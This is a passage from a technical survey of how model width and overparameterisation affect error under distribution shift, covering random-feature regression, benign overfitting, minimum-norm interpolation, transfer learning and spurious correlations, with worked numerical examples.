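Both senses of stability improve with width here, since the OOD error and the gap under the hard shift both fall. But the gap falls more slowly than the ID error, so the hard shift raises the error by 15% at $N/n = 1.1$ and by 49% in the limit of infinite width. The larger model is therefore more robust when measured by the difference between the two errors, which is what the theorem concerns, but less robust when measured by their ratio.

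The gap also persists as the width grows, because past the threshold the fractions $w_i$ no longer depend on the width. In the example, the model misses about 12% of the true coefficients along the strong directions and 36% along the weak ones, however many features it has. Extra features only average out the randomness of the features, so learning the weak directions better requires more data.

Because ID error and OOD error both depend on the width only through $n/(N-n)$, plotting one against the other for models of different widths gives an exact straight line. Its slope is the ratio of the two values of $b$. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that this slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. It is 1.14 and 0.91 in the two cases here, and the hard-shift line is

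$$R_Q \approx 0.04 + 1.14\,R_P .$$

A reduction in ID error therefore comes with a slightly larger reduction in OOD error, which is why the gap narrows. (Real image classifiers show similar lines, the subject of a later section.)

Below the threshold, the relation is strongly curved. A model with almost no features predicts roughly zero everywhere, so its error is about 1 on both kinds of data and the gap is almost zero. As width increases, the gap under the hard shift grows from near zero, without bound at the threshold, and then falls to 0.05.

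### The conditions behind the result

The most important condition is that the relation between input and label stays the same. If the true coefficients change by $\Delta$, even a model that had learned the old coefficients perfectly has an excess error of $\Delta^\top\Sigma_*\Delta$ on the new data. Patil and colleagues' error formula for ridge regression includes this as a separate term. The term doesn't depend on the fitted model, so adding features can't reduce it.

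Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that the true coefficients have no preferred direction. Otherwise the outcome would depend on whether those coefficients lie along the directions that the shift emphasises.

*Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, assumes throughout that training and test inputs have the same average variance, since practitioners usually standardise their data. This assumption matters, because some odd behaviour appears when the longer paper drops it.

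The activation function $u\,e^{-u^2}$ is nearly linear for small $u$ but flattens and then falls as $u$ grows. If the average input variance drops from 1 in training to 0.25 in use, the linear part of each feature becomes about 2.8 times as strong. A model that learned the right coefficients in training then overestimates all of them. As the model's capacity grows, its estimates overshoot the correct values, at different capacities in different directions. In one such example with a fixed ridge penalty, the OOD error rose with width even past the threshold.

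ReLU features avoid this problem. Multiplying an input by a positive constant multiplies a ReLU feature by the same constant, so the extra conditions on scale hold for every hard shift.

The assumption of no ridge penalty is the least worrying of the conditions. With a positive penalty, the ID–OOD relation past the threshold is no longer exactly linear, but the deviations in the numerical examples are small. The proof that variance falls with width also assumes no penalty, but the calculations suggest that the result holds with one.

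Even with matched scales, a harder shift is guaranteed to produce a larger error only if the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is at most $\omega$. In one case with four times as many input dimensions as examples and a noise variance of 4, an easy shift produced a larger error than a hard one. The nonlinearity of the features acts like a ridge penalty, which keeps fitted noise out of the weakest directions. Predictions on test data that favour the strong directions can therefore contain more of that noise.

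If the noise is small, a weaker result holds even for shifts outside the ordering. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that the OOD error lies between two multiples of the ID error, and they calculate these multiples from how $\mu^*_i/\mu_i$ varies with $\mu_i$. In the two-level example with equal test variances, the multiples are 1 and 2. These bounds are far more informative than the density ratio $C$, which becomes useless in high dimensions.

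### Choosing the penalty before or after the shift

A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the double-descent peak when there is no shift. Under a shift, the penalty that minimises in-distribution error can differ from the one that minimises out-of-distribution error.

Tripuraneni and colleagues compared two ways of tuning the penalty on a steeper two-level covariance, in which a fifth of the variances are 4 and the rest 1/4, with a noise variance of 1. When they tuned it on the shifted distribution, the peak disappeared and the OOD error never rose with width. When they tuned it on the training distribution, the OOD error under hard shifts still rose over part of the range of widths. This rise was not at the interpolation threshold, so it may have a different cause from the usual peak.

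Below the threshold, the best penalty under a hard shift was much larger than the best penalty for the training distribution. Above it, the two were similar, and in the limit of infinite width they are provably equal. With matched scales, the best penalty in that limit is proportional to $\sigma^2 - \omega$, which doesn't depend on the test covariance. A wide model is therefore easier to tune for an unknown shift, because validation data from the training distribution is enough.

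In the ReLU example, $\sigma^2 - \omega$ is about $-0.26$, so the best penalty is negative. The nonlinearity already regularises the fit more than the small amount of noise warrants, and a negative penalty cancels the excess. In the infinite-width limit, the best penalty lowers the ID error from 0.109 to 0.079 and the OOD error under the hard shift from 0.162 to 0.116.

For ridge regression on the inputs, Patil and colleagues show that the best penalty is independent of the test covariance at any ratio of features to examples, again provided that the true coefficients have no preferred direction. They consider this assumption unrealistic. For fixed coefficients, the best penalty generally depends on the shift and may be negative past the threshold, even when all training variances are equal and the best ID penalty is positive. This happens because an overparameterised fit underestimates the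 signal, which causes a large error if the new inputs vary mostly along the signal. A negative penalty can then reduce the total error by partly correcting the underestimate, even though it increases the variance.

They found the same tendency in real images of handwritten digits when they used ridge regression to predict each digit's value and removed some digits from the test data. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the fours, and $-0.48$ without the twos, threes and fours.

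They also prove that, with the penalty tuned on the shifted distribution, OOD error never increases as the number of examples grows, however the inputs and true coefficients change. This removes the double descent in sample size, but larger models still do not do better in their setting. Adding features at a fixed number of examples raises the tuned error, because each feature brings a new coefficient to estimate. Tripuraneni and colleagues, by contrast, hold the input dimension fixed and add features computed from the same inputs. Both tuning results on shifted data assume labelled data from the new distribution, or some other way of knowing the best penalty.

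### When other training choices vary

Besides width, models can differ in their penalty, training-set size, label noise and training loss. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, asked when OOD error is a function of ID error alone, regardless of these differences. They studied high-dimensional linear models with a ridge penalty and normally distributed inputs. In the simplest version of their theory, the training inputs vary equally in some directions and not at all in the others.

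For squared error, they prove that such a relation exists only if the shift is unrelated to the true coefficients, and that it is then a straight line. Suppose the training inputs vary in 90% of all directions and the new inputs in 80%, with 70% in common, and suppose the new inputs have twice the variance in their directions. If the true coefficients have an average square of 1, the line is

$$R_Q = 1.56\,R_P + 0.20 .$$

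The 0.20 comes from the 10% of directions that appear only in the new data. The model could not have learned anything about these directions in training, whatever the penalty or loss function.

The relation for classification error is more forgiving, because it also holds when the shift favours or avoids the directions of the true coefficients. If there are no new directions, it takes the form

$$\tan(\pi R_Q) = k\,\tan(\pi R_P),$$

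where $k$ is above 1 for shifts that make the task harder. With $k = 2$, an ID error of 1% becomes 2% and one of 10% becomes 18%. The gap is widest at an ID error of about 20%. Below that, a better model has a smaller gap, as in the random-feature result. Above it, the gap narrows again as the model approaches random guessing.

LeJeune and colleagues also show that such relations disappear if one measures performance by logistic or hinge loss, two common training losses for classifiers, instead of by the share of wrong labels. They show that with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, a relation exists only for shifts unrelated to the true coefficients.

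Deep networks followed the theory only in part. LeJeune and colleagues trained several architectures to tell even from odd digits on MNIST and tested them on ARDIS, a harder collection of handwritten digits. Each architecture followed its own curve during training, and accuracy on ARDIS tended to dip when accuracy on MNIST reached about 90%. They attributed this to changes in the features the networks learn, whereas random-feature models have fixed features. The dip was worst in ResNet-50, which did not fit the theory.

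Drawing an ID–OOD line for error requires labels from the new distribution. It may be possible to avoid this by training pairs of models, measuring how much their predictions disagree on unlabelled data from both distributions, and using the line for disagreement in place of the line for error. Earlier experiments with neural networks had found that the two lines coincide.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, tested this idea in the random-feature setting and found that the lines can have the same slope but different intercepts. For two unpenalised models with different random features and the same training data, their formulas give a mean squared disagreement of exactly $2b\,n/(N-n)$ past the threshold. Two very wide models thus agree almost perfectly even where both are wrong, and the disagreement line passes through zero while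 the error line need not. In the two-level example, the disagreement line would predict an OOD error of 0.12 for a very wide model, but the true value is 0.16.

Tripuraneni and colleagues considered only the finished fit. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for the OOD error of random-feature models during training by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. These formulas make it possible to calculate how early stopping affects error under a covariate shift.

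### Nonlinear targets and fitted noise

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They also use ReLU random features, but their target is an unknown nonlinear function $g$, and they assume the conditions for benign overfitting. They produce the shift by adding a random displacement, independent of the input, to each new input, and the label is generated from the displaced input. They consider the worst distribution of displacements whose size stays within a limit set by $\tau$.

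While the excess ID error tends to zero, the excess OOD error under such a shift does not. They prove that it is at least

$$c\,\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac{d}{N} + \frac{\text{input variance in weak directions}}{\text{total input variance}}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. A model can therefore have almost no excess ID error and still have a substantial gap. The lower bound is proportional to the noise variance, because the error comes from noise that the model stored in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. The displacement adds variance in those directions, and the stored noise then affects the predictions.

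Extra width shrinks the term $d/N$. But in both input distributions that Hao and colleagues work out, nearly all the variance lies in weak directions, so the other term stays close to 1. Going from $N = d$ to infinite width would only halve the lower bound. Their upper bound also contains $d/N$, alongside terms that don't shrink with width, and has a different unspecified constant. The bounds are consistent with a useful reduction in OOD error but don't determine its size.

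In their simulations, OOD error fell as they added features, for both a linear and a nonlinear target. The theorem requires at least $n^4$ input dimensions, which is 2.56 million for their 40 training examples, but they used only 40 dimensions. The simulations therefore don't test the theorem, but they suggest that width also helps outside the theorem's conditions.

Hao and colleagues also prove that averaging the predictions of several independently drawn models reduces OOD error, and that the benefit fades as each model becomes very wide. The random-feature formulas are consistent with this, since averaging $K$ models trained on the same data divides the term $b\,n/(N-n)$ by $K$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. In the two-level example, averaging two models with $N = 2n$ lowers the OOD error under the hard shift from 0.51 to 0.34. A single model with $N = 4n$, which has the same total number of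 features, lowers it further, to 0.28.

These comparisons all use unpenalised models, so they do not show whether an ensemble would beat a single model with a well-tuned ridge penalty. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes an earlier result that no ensemble did better than well-tuned ridge regression for linear regression without a shift. It studies the same question for training data that mix clusters with different input distributions.

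## Fitted noise and changes in the input covariance

Hao and colleagues' lower bound comes from stored label noise, which we can follow direction by direction for the minimum-norm interpolator.

As in the account of benign overfitting, the fit absorbs a label error $\varepsilon_i$ by adding to the coefficients a small multiple of the part of example $i$ that lies in the weak directions. If the training variances $\mu_j$ of these directions sum to $T$, the multiple is about $\varepsilon_i/T$. Over $n$ examples, this gives the coefficient along weak direction $j$ a noise variance of about $n\sigma^2\mu_j/T^2$. Along a strong direction, the noise variance is about $\sigma^2/(n\mu_i)$, as in ordinary least squares. To get the error on new inputs, we multiply each of these by $\mu^*$, the variance of the new inputs along the same direction, and add them up:

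$$\sigma^2\left[\frac1n\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\mu^*_i}{\mu_i} \;+\; \frac{n\sum_{j>k}\mu_j\,\mu^*_j}{T^2}\right].$$

Here $k$ is the number of strong directions. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) proved upper and lower bounds of this form that agree up to a constant factor. They change only the test covariance, not the training data or the fitted model. They assume that there are enough weak directions for benign overfitting and that the training and test covariances have the same principal directions. Unlike the results of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the bounds hold for finite samples.

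In the earlier example with 10,000 examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.0001, the noise in the weak directions contributes $0.01\sigma^2$. If the new inputs have a variance of 0.01 in every weak direction, this becomes $\sigma^2$, as much as the label noise. With a variance of 1 in every direction, it becomes $100\sigma^2$. But strengthening a single weak direction to a variance of 1 adds only $0.0001\sigma^2$, because each direction holds so little of the noise. A shift must therefore strengthen very many weak directions, or a few of them enormously, to do damage.

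The same shift also increases the error from any true signal in the weak directions, since the model has learned almost none of it. In the experiments of Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, this bias was negligible next to the variance. One possible remedy is principal component regression, which discards the weak directions before fitting. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) shows that this can converge faster under certain conditions.

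### Helpful and harmful shifts

Suppose a shift multiplies the variance of every strong direction by $a$ and that of every weak direction by $b$. Up to constants, the noise contribution then changes from

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn + \frac nR\right) \quad\text{to}\quad \sigma^2\left(a\,\frac kn + b\,\frac nR\right),$$

where $R$ is the effective rank of the weak directions, $R_{k}(\Sigma)$ in the earlier notation (simply their number if their variances are equal).

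Mallinar, Zane and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the excess error is lower on the new data than on the training distribution, and malignant if it is higher. A shift that strengthens every direction is malignant, and one that weakens every direction is beneficial. If $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of 1, whether the shift is beneficial or malignant depends on $R$. The table gives the noise contribution, in multiples of $\sigma^2$, for 60 examples and ten strong directions.

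| | $R = 100$ | $R = 2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| $a = 2$, $b = 0.1$ | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| $a = 0.1$, $b = 2$ | 1.22 | 0.08 |

With 100 weak directions, most of the error comes from noise fitted along them. The first shift weakens those directions, which lowers the error more than doubling the variance of the strong directions raises it. With 2,000 weak directions, the fitted noise adds almost no error even without a shift, so weakening them helps little and the doubled variance of the strong directions raises the error overall. The two effects cancel when $(a-1)k/n = (1-b)n/R$, which gives $R = 324$ for this shift.

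Adding weak directions therefore lowered the OOD error from 0.39 to 0.34, but it also moved the robustness gap from $-0.37$ to $+0.14$, turning a helpful shift into a harmful one. Someone who judged the two models by the gap would choose the one that does worse on the shifted data. Under the second shift, OOD error and the gap both improve as weak directions are added.

These figures leave out constant factors, which the formula of Canatar and colleagues includes. For the first shift, the formula gives an OOD error of 0.90 at $R=100$ and 0.41 at $R=2{,}000$, compared with 1.40 and 0.23 without a shift. The shift now changes from reducing the error to increasing it at about $R = 225$, but the pattern is the same.

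This is consistent with the theorem that extra width never increases the gap under a hard shift, which covers only shifts that Tripuraneni and colleagues can rank as hard. Neither shift in the table can be ranked against having no shift. The first shift roughly doubles the total variance of the inputs, which would count as harder, but it also moves variance towards the strong directions, which would count as easier.

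Mallinar, Zane and colleagues call overparameterisation mild when $n/R$ is much larger than

$$\left|\frac{a-1}{1-b}\right|\cdot\frac kn$$

and severe when it is much smaller. When it is mild, what happens in the weak directions decides whether a shift helps. When it is severe, the strong directions decide, as they would in an ordinary regression on $k$ features. The names are a little misleading because the boundary depends on the shift as well as the model. In the example it is at $R=324$ for the first shift and $R=400$ for the second, so a model with $R=350$ is on the severe side for one and the mild side for the other.

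The effect of the shift also changes sign below the interpolation threshold. When the number of features $p$ is smaller than the number of examples, the least-squares formula from the previous section gives a shifted error proportional to $20 + 0.1(p-10)$ and an unshifted error proportional to $p$. The first shift therefore raises the error with up to 21 features and lowers it from 22 onwards, until the model is far enough past the threshold for the shift to raise it again. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues simulated this example, with weak variances a millionth of the strong ones, and found a change of sign on each side of the double-descent peak.

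As the number of examples grows, the variance still vanishes under a shift if $a$ grows more slowly than $n/k$ and $b$ grows more slowly than $R/n$. Adding weak directions therefore makes the model more robust to increases in the weak variances, but no more robust to increases in the strong ones.

### Blurred and noisy photographs

To test the theory on real images, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem, fitted the minimum-norm interpolator directly to the pixels, and tested it on corrupted versions of the test images. Blurring removes fine detail and so reduces the variance of the inputs, and accuracy was higher on blurred images than on the originals. Random pixel noise adds variance in the weak directions, and it lowered accuracy.

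Applying both corruptions to the same image weakens the strong directions and strengthens the weak ones, so $a$ is below 1 and $b$ is above 1. The theory predicts that this helps a severely overparameterised model and hurts a mildly overparameterised one. The combined corruption did help with 500 training images and hurt with 2,000, even in a case where it added only a little variance to the weak directions. The reverse test, adding noise to the high-variance directions of the blurred images so that $a$ is above 1 and $b$ is below 1, also matched the theory's prediction.

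The agreement is encouraging because the photographs break two of the theorem's assumptions. Corruption changes the principal directions as well as the variances, and no linear rule generates the labels. But both models had the same 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel. The severely overparameterised model was overparameterised to that degree because it had less training data, so the experiment doesn't show what adding parameters would do.

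### Input dimension and parameter count

In linear regression on the raw inputs, the number of parameters equals the input dimension, but in a neural network the two can vary independently. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on 200 examples with noisy labels, using 20 or 2,000 input dimensions and 512 or 2,048 units per hidden layer. They trained until the training loss fell below 0.000005, so the networks practically interpolated the noise.

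The training inputs had variance $1/(i\ln^3(i+1))$ along direction $i$, a pattern for which a linear interpolator overfits benignly. In one shifted test set, each variance was divided by $\ln(i+1)$, and in the other it was multiplied by the same factor, which is 7.6 for the 2,000th direction. In theory, the first shift should improve the interpolator's performance and the second should worsen it.

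With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks behaved as the linear theory predicts. With 20, both shifts raised the error, although the one predicted to help raised it less. Hidden-layer width made no qualitative difference in either case. ResNet image classifiers trained to interpolate CIFAR-10 behaved like the networks with 20 inputs. They did worse on blurred images than on the originals, and worse still on noisy ones.

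Grouping the networks by parameter count would have been misleading. If the three layers of weights connect two hidden layers of equal width, the wide network with 20 inputs has about 4.2 million parameters and the narrow one with 2,000 inputs has about 1.3 million, but only the smaller one behaved like a high-dimensional interpolator. Even the smallest network had more than a thousand parameters per training example, so these results don't show how width affects networks near the interpolation threshold.

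This is a serious obstacle to applying the linear results to deep learning. A linear interpolator is protected by $R$, the effective rank of the weak input directions, which can't be determined from a parameter count. Zane (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Veridical Deep Learning in Hard Regimes* includes this work, points out that practical networks usually have far more parameters than examples but not more input dimensions than examples. ImageNet, for example, has over a million photographs, which networks commonly process as about 150,000 numbers each. The experiments give no reason to expect that a shift will help networks like these just because it helps the minimum-norm interpolator.

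### Noisy inputs with clean labels

*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) studies noise in the inputs rather than the labels. Its models are linear denoisers, which recover a clean image from a noisy copy by multiplying its pixels by a learned matrix $W$. Training selects the minimum-norm $W$ among those with the lowest squared error. As in the work on minimum-norm interpolation, the distribution shift changes only the test data.

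They assume that the clean images lie in a subspace of low dimension, although the noise does not. With $d$ pixels, the test error is then

$$\text{error in recovering the clean images} \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{d}\,\|W\|^2 ,$$

where $\eta^2/d$ is the variance of the test noise in each pixel and $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The second term doesn't depend on the test images at all. Near $d = N$, where $N$ is the number of training images, $\|W\|$ becomes very large, so the error peaks there whichever images one tests on. Raising the level of the test noise makes the peak higher.

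Kausik and colleagues trained denoisers on CIFAR and tested them on CIFAR, on STL10 (another collection of photographs) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The double-descent peak appeared on all three test sets. When they projected the images onto a few of the strongest directions of the training images, to match the low-dimensional assumption, their formula predicted the error to within 1% on average. It was less accurate on unprojected images, but still followed the error curves well.

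Fitting the noise is seldom benign here. The baseline for comparison is a denoiser that minimises the training error averaged over all possible draws of the noise. For a fixed ratio $c = d/N$ above 1, the trained denoiser's relative excess error over this baseline tends to $1/(c-1)$, provided the total squared size of the clean training images grows more slowly than their number. The excess is 100% with twice as many pixels as images and 10% with eleven times as many. It vanishes only as the ratio becomes extremely large or, below the threshold, extremely small. Choosing the best level of training noise doesn't remove the peak, whereas a well-chosen ridge penalty does in ordinary regression.

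### When the training inputs change

The pretraining distribution can also change while the test distribution stays fixed. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analysed a two-step method of this kind. It first fits the minimum-norm interpolator to data from a source task, then picks the exact fit to the target task's data that is closest to the source solution.

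Gradient descent does the same if it starts from the source solution, because it leaves the component perpendicular to the training inputs unchanged. In transfer learning this component comes from the source task, so the model can have useful coefficients in directions the target data do not cover. The component also contains noise fitted on the source task, which always raises the variance.

Suppose there are 500 features of equal variance and 50 target examples, the true coefficients have a squared length of 10, the noise variance is 1, and the squared distance between the true coefficients of the source and target tasks is 4. Without transfer, the expected excess error is 9.1. It falls to 7.2 with 295 source examples, which is the best number here, but rises to 12.5 with 450, because the source model is then close to its own interpolation threshold at 500 examples. The double-descent peak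 of pretraining can therefore increase the final model's error even when the target data are far from their own threshold.

Kim and colleagues identify what they call a free-lunch shift, in which the source inputs have the same principal directions as the target inputs but variances $\alpha$ times as large, where $\alpha > 1$. The shift divides the variance inherited from the source by $\alpha$ and leaves the bias unchanged. The variance falls because larger inputs with the same amount of label noise allow the coefficients to be estimated more precisely. With $\alpha = 4$, the error with 295 source examples falls from 7.2 to 6.3. The formula at the start of this section gives the same factor, since multiplying every training variance by $\alpha$ divides both of its terms by $\alpha$.

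### When training and test inputs change together

Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, asked which changes to a covariance leave benign overfitting intact. In their comparison, the model is fitted afresh after the change, and the training and test inputs both have the new covariance, so there is no shift between them.

The variance of the fit can be written as $\sigma^2 v/(1-v)$, where $v$ lies between 0 and 1, and overfitting the noise is benign if $v$ tends to zero. Changing the covariance in $k$ directions, by any amount, provably changes $v$ by at most $3k/n$. But a modest change to $n$ weak directions can end benign overfitting. These theorems concern the standard large-sample formula for the error, which can be inaccurate for real data.

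Applying the same changes to the test inputs alone gives almost the opposite result. The table shows two of their cases. The first has 200 training examples and 4,000 directions of equal variance, and the second has 1,000 training examples, one strong direction and a million weak ones. Entries are multiples of $\sigma^2$, and the column for test inputs alone again uses the formula of Canatar and colleagues.

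| Change in variance | No change | Test inputs only | Training and test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, a million times larger | 0.05 | 13 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 weak directions, each 1,000 times larger | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.17 |

In the first example, a model trained before the change has a slightly wrong coefficient in one direction, and the new inputs magnify that error a million times. A model trained after the change is fitted to inputs that vary enormously in that direction, so its estimate of the coefficient is almost perfect. In the second example, the old model's noise is spread over a million directions, only a thousand of which have become stronger. Much of the new model's noise is in those thousand directions, which are too few to dilute it.

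Laitinen Imanov and colleagues also tested such changes on 3,000 random ReLU features of handwritten digits, with 300 training examples. Fitted noise contributed about $1.3\sigma^2$ to the error before any change. Multiplying the variances of the five strongest directions by 1,000 made no real difference, and multiplying those of 300 weak directions by the same factor raised the contribution to about $2.7\sigma^2$, both as the theory predicted. But amplifying the 20 strongest directions raised it to about $3.4\sigma^2$, where the theory predicted no change. They attribute this to dependence between the strong and weak directions in real images, which a theory based only on variances can't capture.

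A very strong input direction is safe only if the labels depend on it in the same way in training and test data. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) shows that if the dependence differs, overfitting becomes catastrophic once the direction is strong enough.

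## Spurious correlations and changed input-label relations, where extra parameters can hurt

The theorem that extra width never raises OOD error past the interpolation threshold assumes a fixed relation between input and label, an assumption that spurious correlations break. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on data with such correlations, giving extra weight to the rare groups. As the models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose.

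### Average error falls and worst-group error rises

The experiments used two datasets of photographs. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blonde hair from other hair. Most of the blonde people are women, and blonde men make up less than 1% of the training data. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land.

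The training loss gave every group the same total weight, by dividing each example's loss by its group's share $\hat p_g$ of the training data:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

This is known as upweighting the minority. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ten-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a fixed, pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression to 1 to 10,000 random ReLU features of its output. They also built an artificial data set with the same structure.

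| Worst-group test error | Best small model | Models that fit the training data exactly |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The best small models did not fully fit their training data. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. The wide networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most of the blond men in new data.

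Sagawa and colleagues used artificial data to test the cause. Each input had 100 core coordinates, which depended on the label, and 100 spurious ones, which matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. The core coordinates were much noisier than the spurious ones. When they replaced the spurious coordinates with pure noise, the large models had the lowest worst-group error.

Whether extra parameters hurt performance on the worst group depended on two properties of the data. The first was the majority share, the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. When the groups were equal in size, the large models beat all the small ones even on the worst group. The second was how informative the spurious feature was relative to the core feature, measured by the ratio of their noise variances. Extra parameters did harm only when the spurious feature was at least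 as informative as the core one. Average error fell with model size in every case.

### Why an exact fit favours the spurious feature

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how much a model has to memorise. A model that relies on the spurious feature must memorise only the few exceptions, whereas one that relies on a noisy core feature must memorise every example, in any group, that the noise pushes to the wrong side. If the exceptions are rare enough, relying on the spurious feature requires less memorisation, and training's bias towards small coefficients favours it.

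Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 training examples with labels of $+1$ or $-1$. The spurious feature equals the label in 950 of them (the majority) and its opposite in the other 50 (the minority). The core feature is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each input also includes a high-dimensional noise vector of length 1, almost perpendicular to the noise vectors of the other inputs. An exact fit must give every example a margin (its label times the model's score) of at least 1.

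As in benign overfitting, the model can raise one example's margin by $m$ by adding $m$ times that example's noise vector to the coefficients. This adds $m^2$ to the squared length of the coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.9 on the spurious feature alone, each majority example needs another 0.1 and each minority example another 1.9. The squared length is then

$$0.9^2 + 950\times 0.1^2 + 50\times 1.9^2 \approx 191 .$$

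Using the core feature alone requires a squared length of about 463. The table gives the smallest squared lengths for this case and three variations, along with the overall shortest fit's error on new minority examples.

| Training set | Spurious feature only | Core feature only | Both features | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 majority, 50 minority | 191 | 463 | 138 | 78% |
| 500 of each | 1,000 | 463 | 463 | 16% |
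| 50 of each | 100 | 47 | 47 | 16% |
| 950 and 50, half the core noise | 191 | 79 | 32 | 12% |

The minimum-norm fit to the original data uses both features, but it relies on the spurious one enough to misclassify about 78% of new minority examples. When the groups are equal in size, the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label, so the fit ignores it. When the core noise is halved, fitting the data with the core feature takes a smaller weight norm than fitting it with the spurious one.

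A small model without the noise vectors can't memorise anything. If the loss gives both groups equal weight, the best coefficient on the spurious feature is zero, and the error is 16% in both groups. The large model has a lower average error on the training mix (4% instead of 16%) but a higher minority error (78% instead of 16%), the same pattern as in the photographs.

The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues covers this kind of model under stricter conditions. It assumes that the minority has at least 100 examples but makes up at most one in 2,001 of the total, and that the spurious feature has very little noise. Under these conditions, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a weighted model with no noise features can stay below one quarter. The proof again compares the squared length needed with the spurious feature, which grows with the number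 of minority examples, to the squared length needed with the core feature, which grows with the total number of examples. The theorem's thresholds are extreme, but the artificial data show the effect with a minority of 10%.

The theorem also assumes that models prefer the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in real data, where the true rule may be accurate but more complicated. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides some evidence of memorisation in neural networks too, reporting a larger gap between training and test accuracy in minority groups than in majority groups.

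These results are consistent with the covariate-shift theorems, which assume that $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. Here, changing the mix of groups changes $P(y\mid x)$, because the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature therefore carries information about the label. In the example, when the core feature is zero and the spurious feature is $+1$, the label is $+1$ with a probability of 95% in the training mix and 50% if the groups are equally common.

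### Why upweighting fails and subsampling works

Upweighting does not change the final classifier in the linear example, so the minority error is 78% with or without it. When a linear model can separate the training classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction that maximises the smallest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. The weights change how quickly each example's loss falls, but a model that separates the classes can bring every loss towards zero.

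Subsampling removes examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In the table, cutting the majority from 950 examples to 50 lowers the minority error from 78% to 16%, because a model that uses the core feature no longer has to memorise hundreds of majority examples. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, both average and worst-group error fell as models grew when the data were subsampled. On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on that subset had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with upweighting had an average error of 11.3% and a worst-group error of 25.6%.

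Strong regularisation also lowered the large upweighted models' worst-group error by keeping them from fitting the training data exactly, but it raised their average error. On CelebA, a small network still did best on the worst group. Stopping training early is another way to avoid an exact fit, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models how loss weights affect overparameterised models early in training.

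A different loss can make an exact fit work without discarding data. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed the vector-scaling loss, which for an example in group $g$ is

$$\omega_g \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta_g\, y f(x) + \iota_g}\big).$$

The weight $\omega_g$ and the added constant $\iota_g$ matter early in training, but their effect disappears if training runs long enough. The factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the model's score, so its effect lasts. A group with a smaller $\Delta_g$ ends up with a larger margin.

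With enough input dimensions, the trained linear model provably fits the target $y/\Delta_g$ on every example. Suppose a data set has 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and $\Delta_g$ is each group's share of the data. The majority targets then have size $1/0.95$ and the minority targets $1/0.05 = 20$. Summed over the examples, the majority pushes the spurious coefficient up by $950/0.95 = 1{,}000$ and the minority pushes it down by $50\times 20 = 1{,}000$, so the two cancel. Both groups push the core coefficient up.

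Under this loss, the worst-group error tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, even with extremely unequal groups. If a small fraction of the training labels is wrong, the error tends to that fraction, so overfitting is benign for the worst group as well. Behnia and colleagues also prove that adjusting only $\omega_g$ and $\iota_g$ can leave the error above a fixed level. Their proof requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one and the number of dimensions to exceed roughly $n^2\log n$. They believe the second condition is stricter than necessary. Like upweighting and subsampling, the method also needs group labels for the training data.

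Ordinary weights are still useful below the interpolation threshold. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied last-layer retraining, in which one keeps a trained network fixed and refits only its final linear layer on new data. This layer often has fewer parameters than there are examples. For two classes, normally distributed features and squared loss, they derived the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates:

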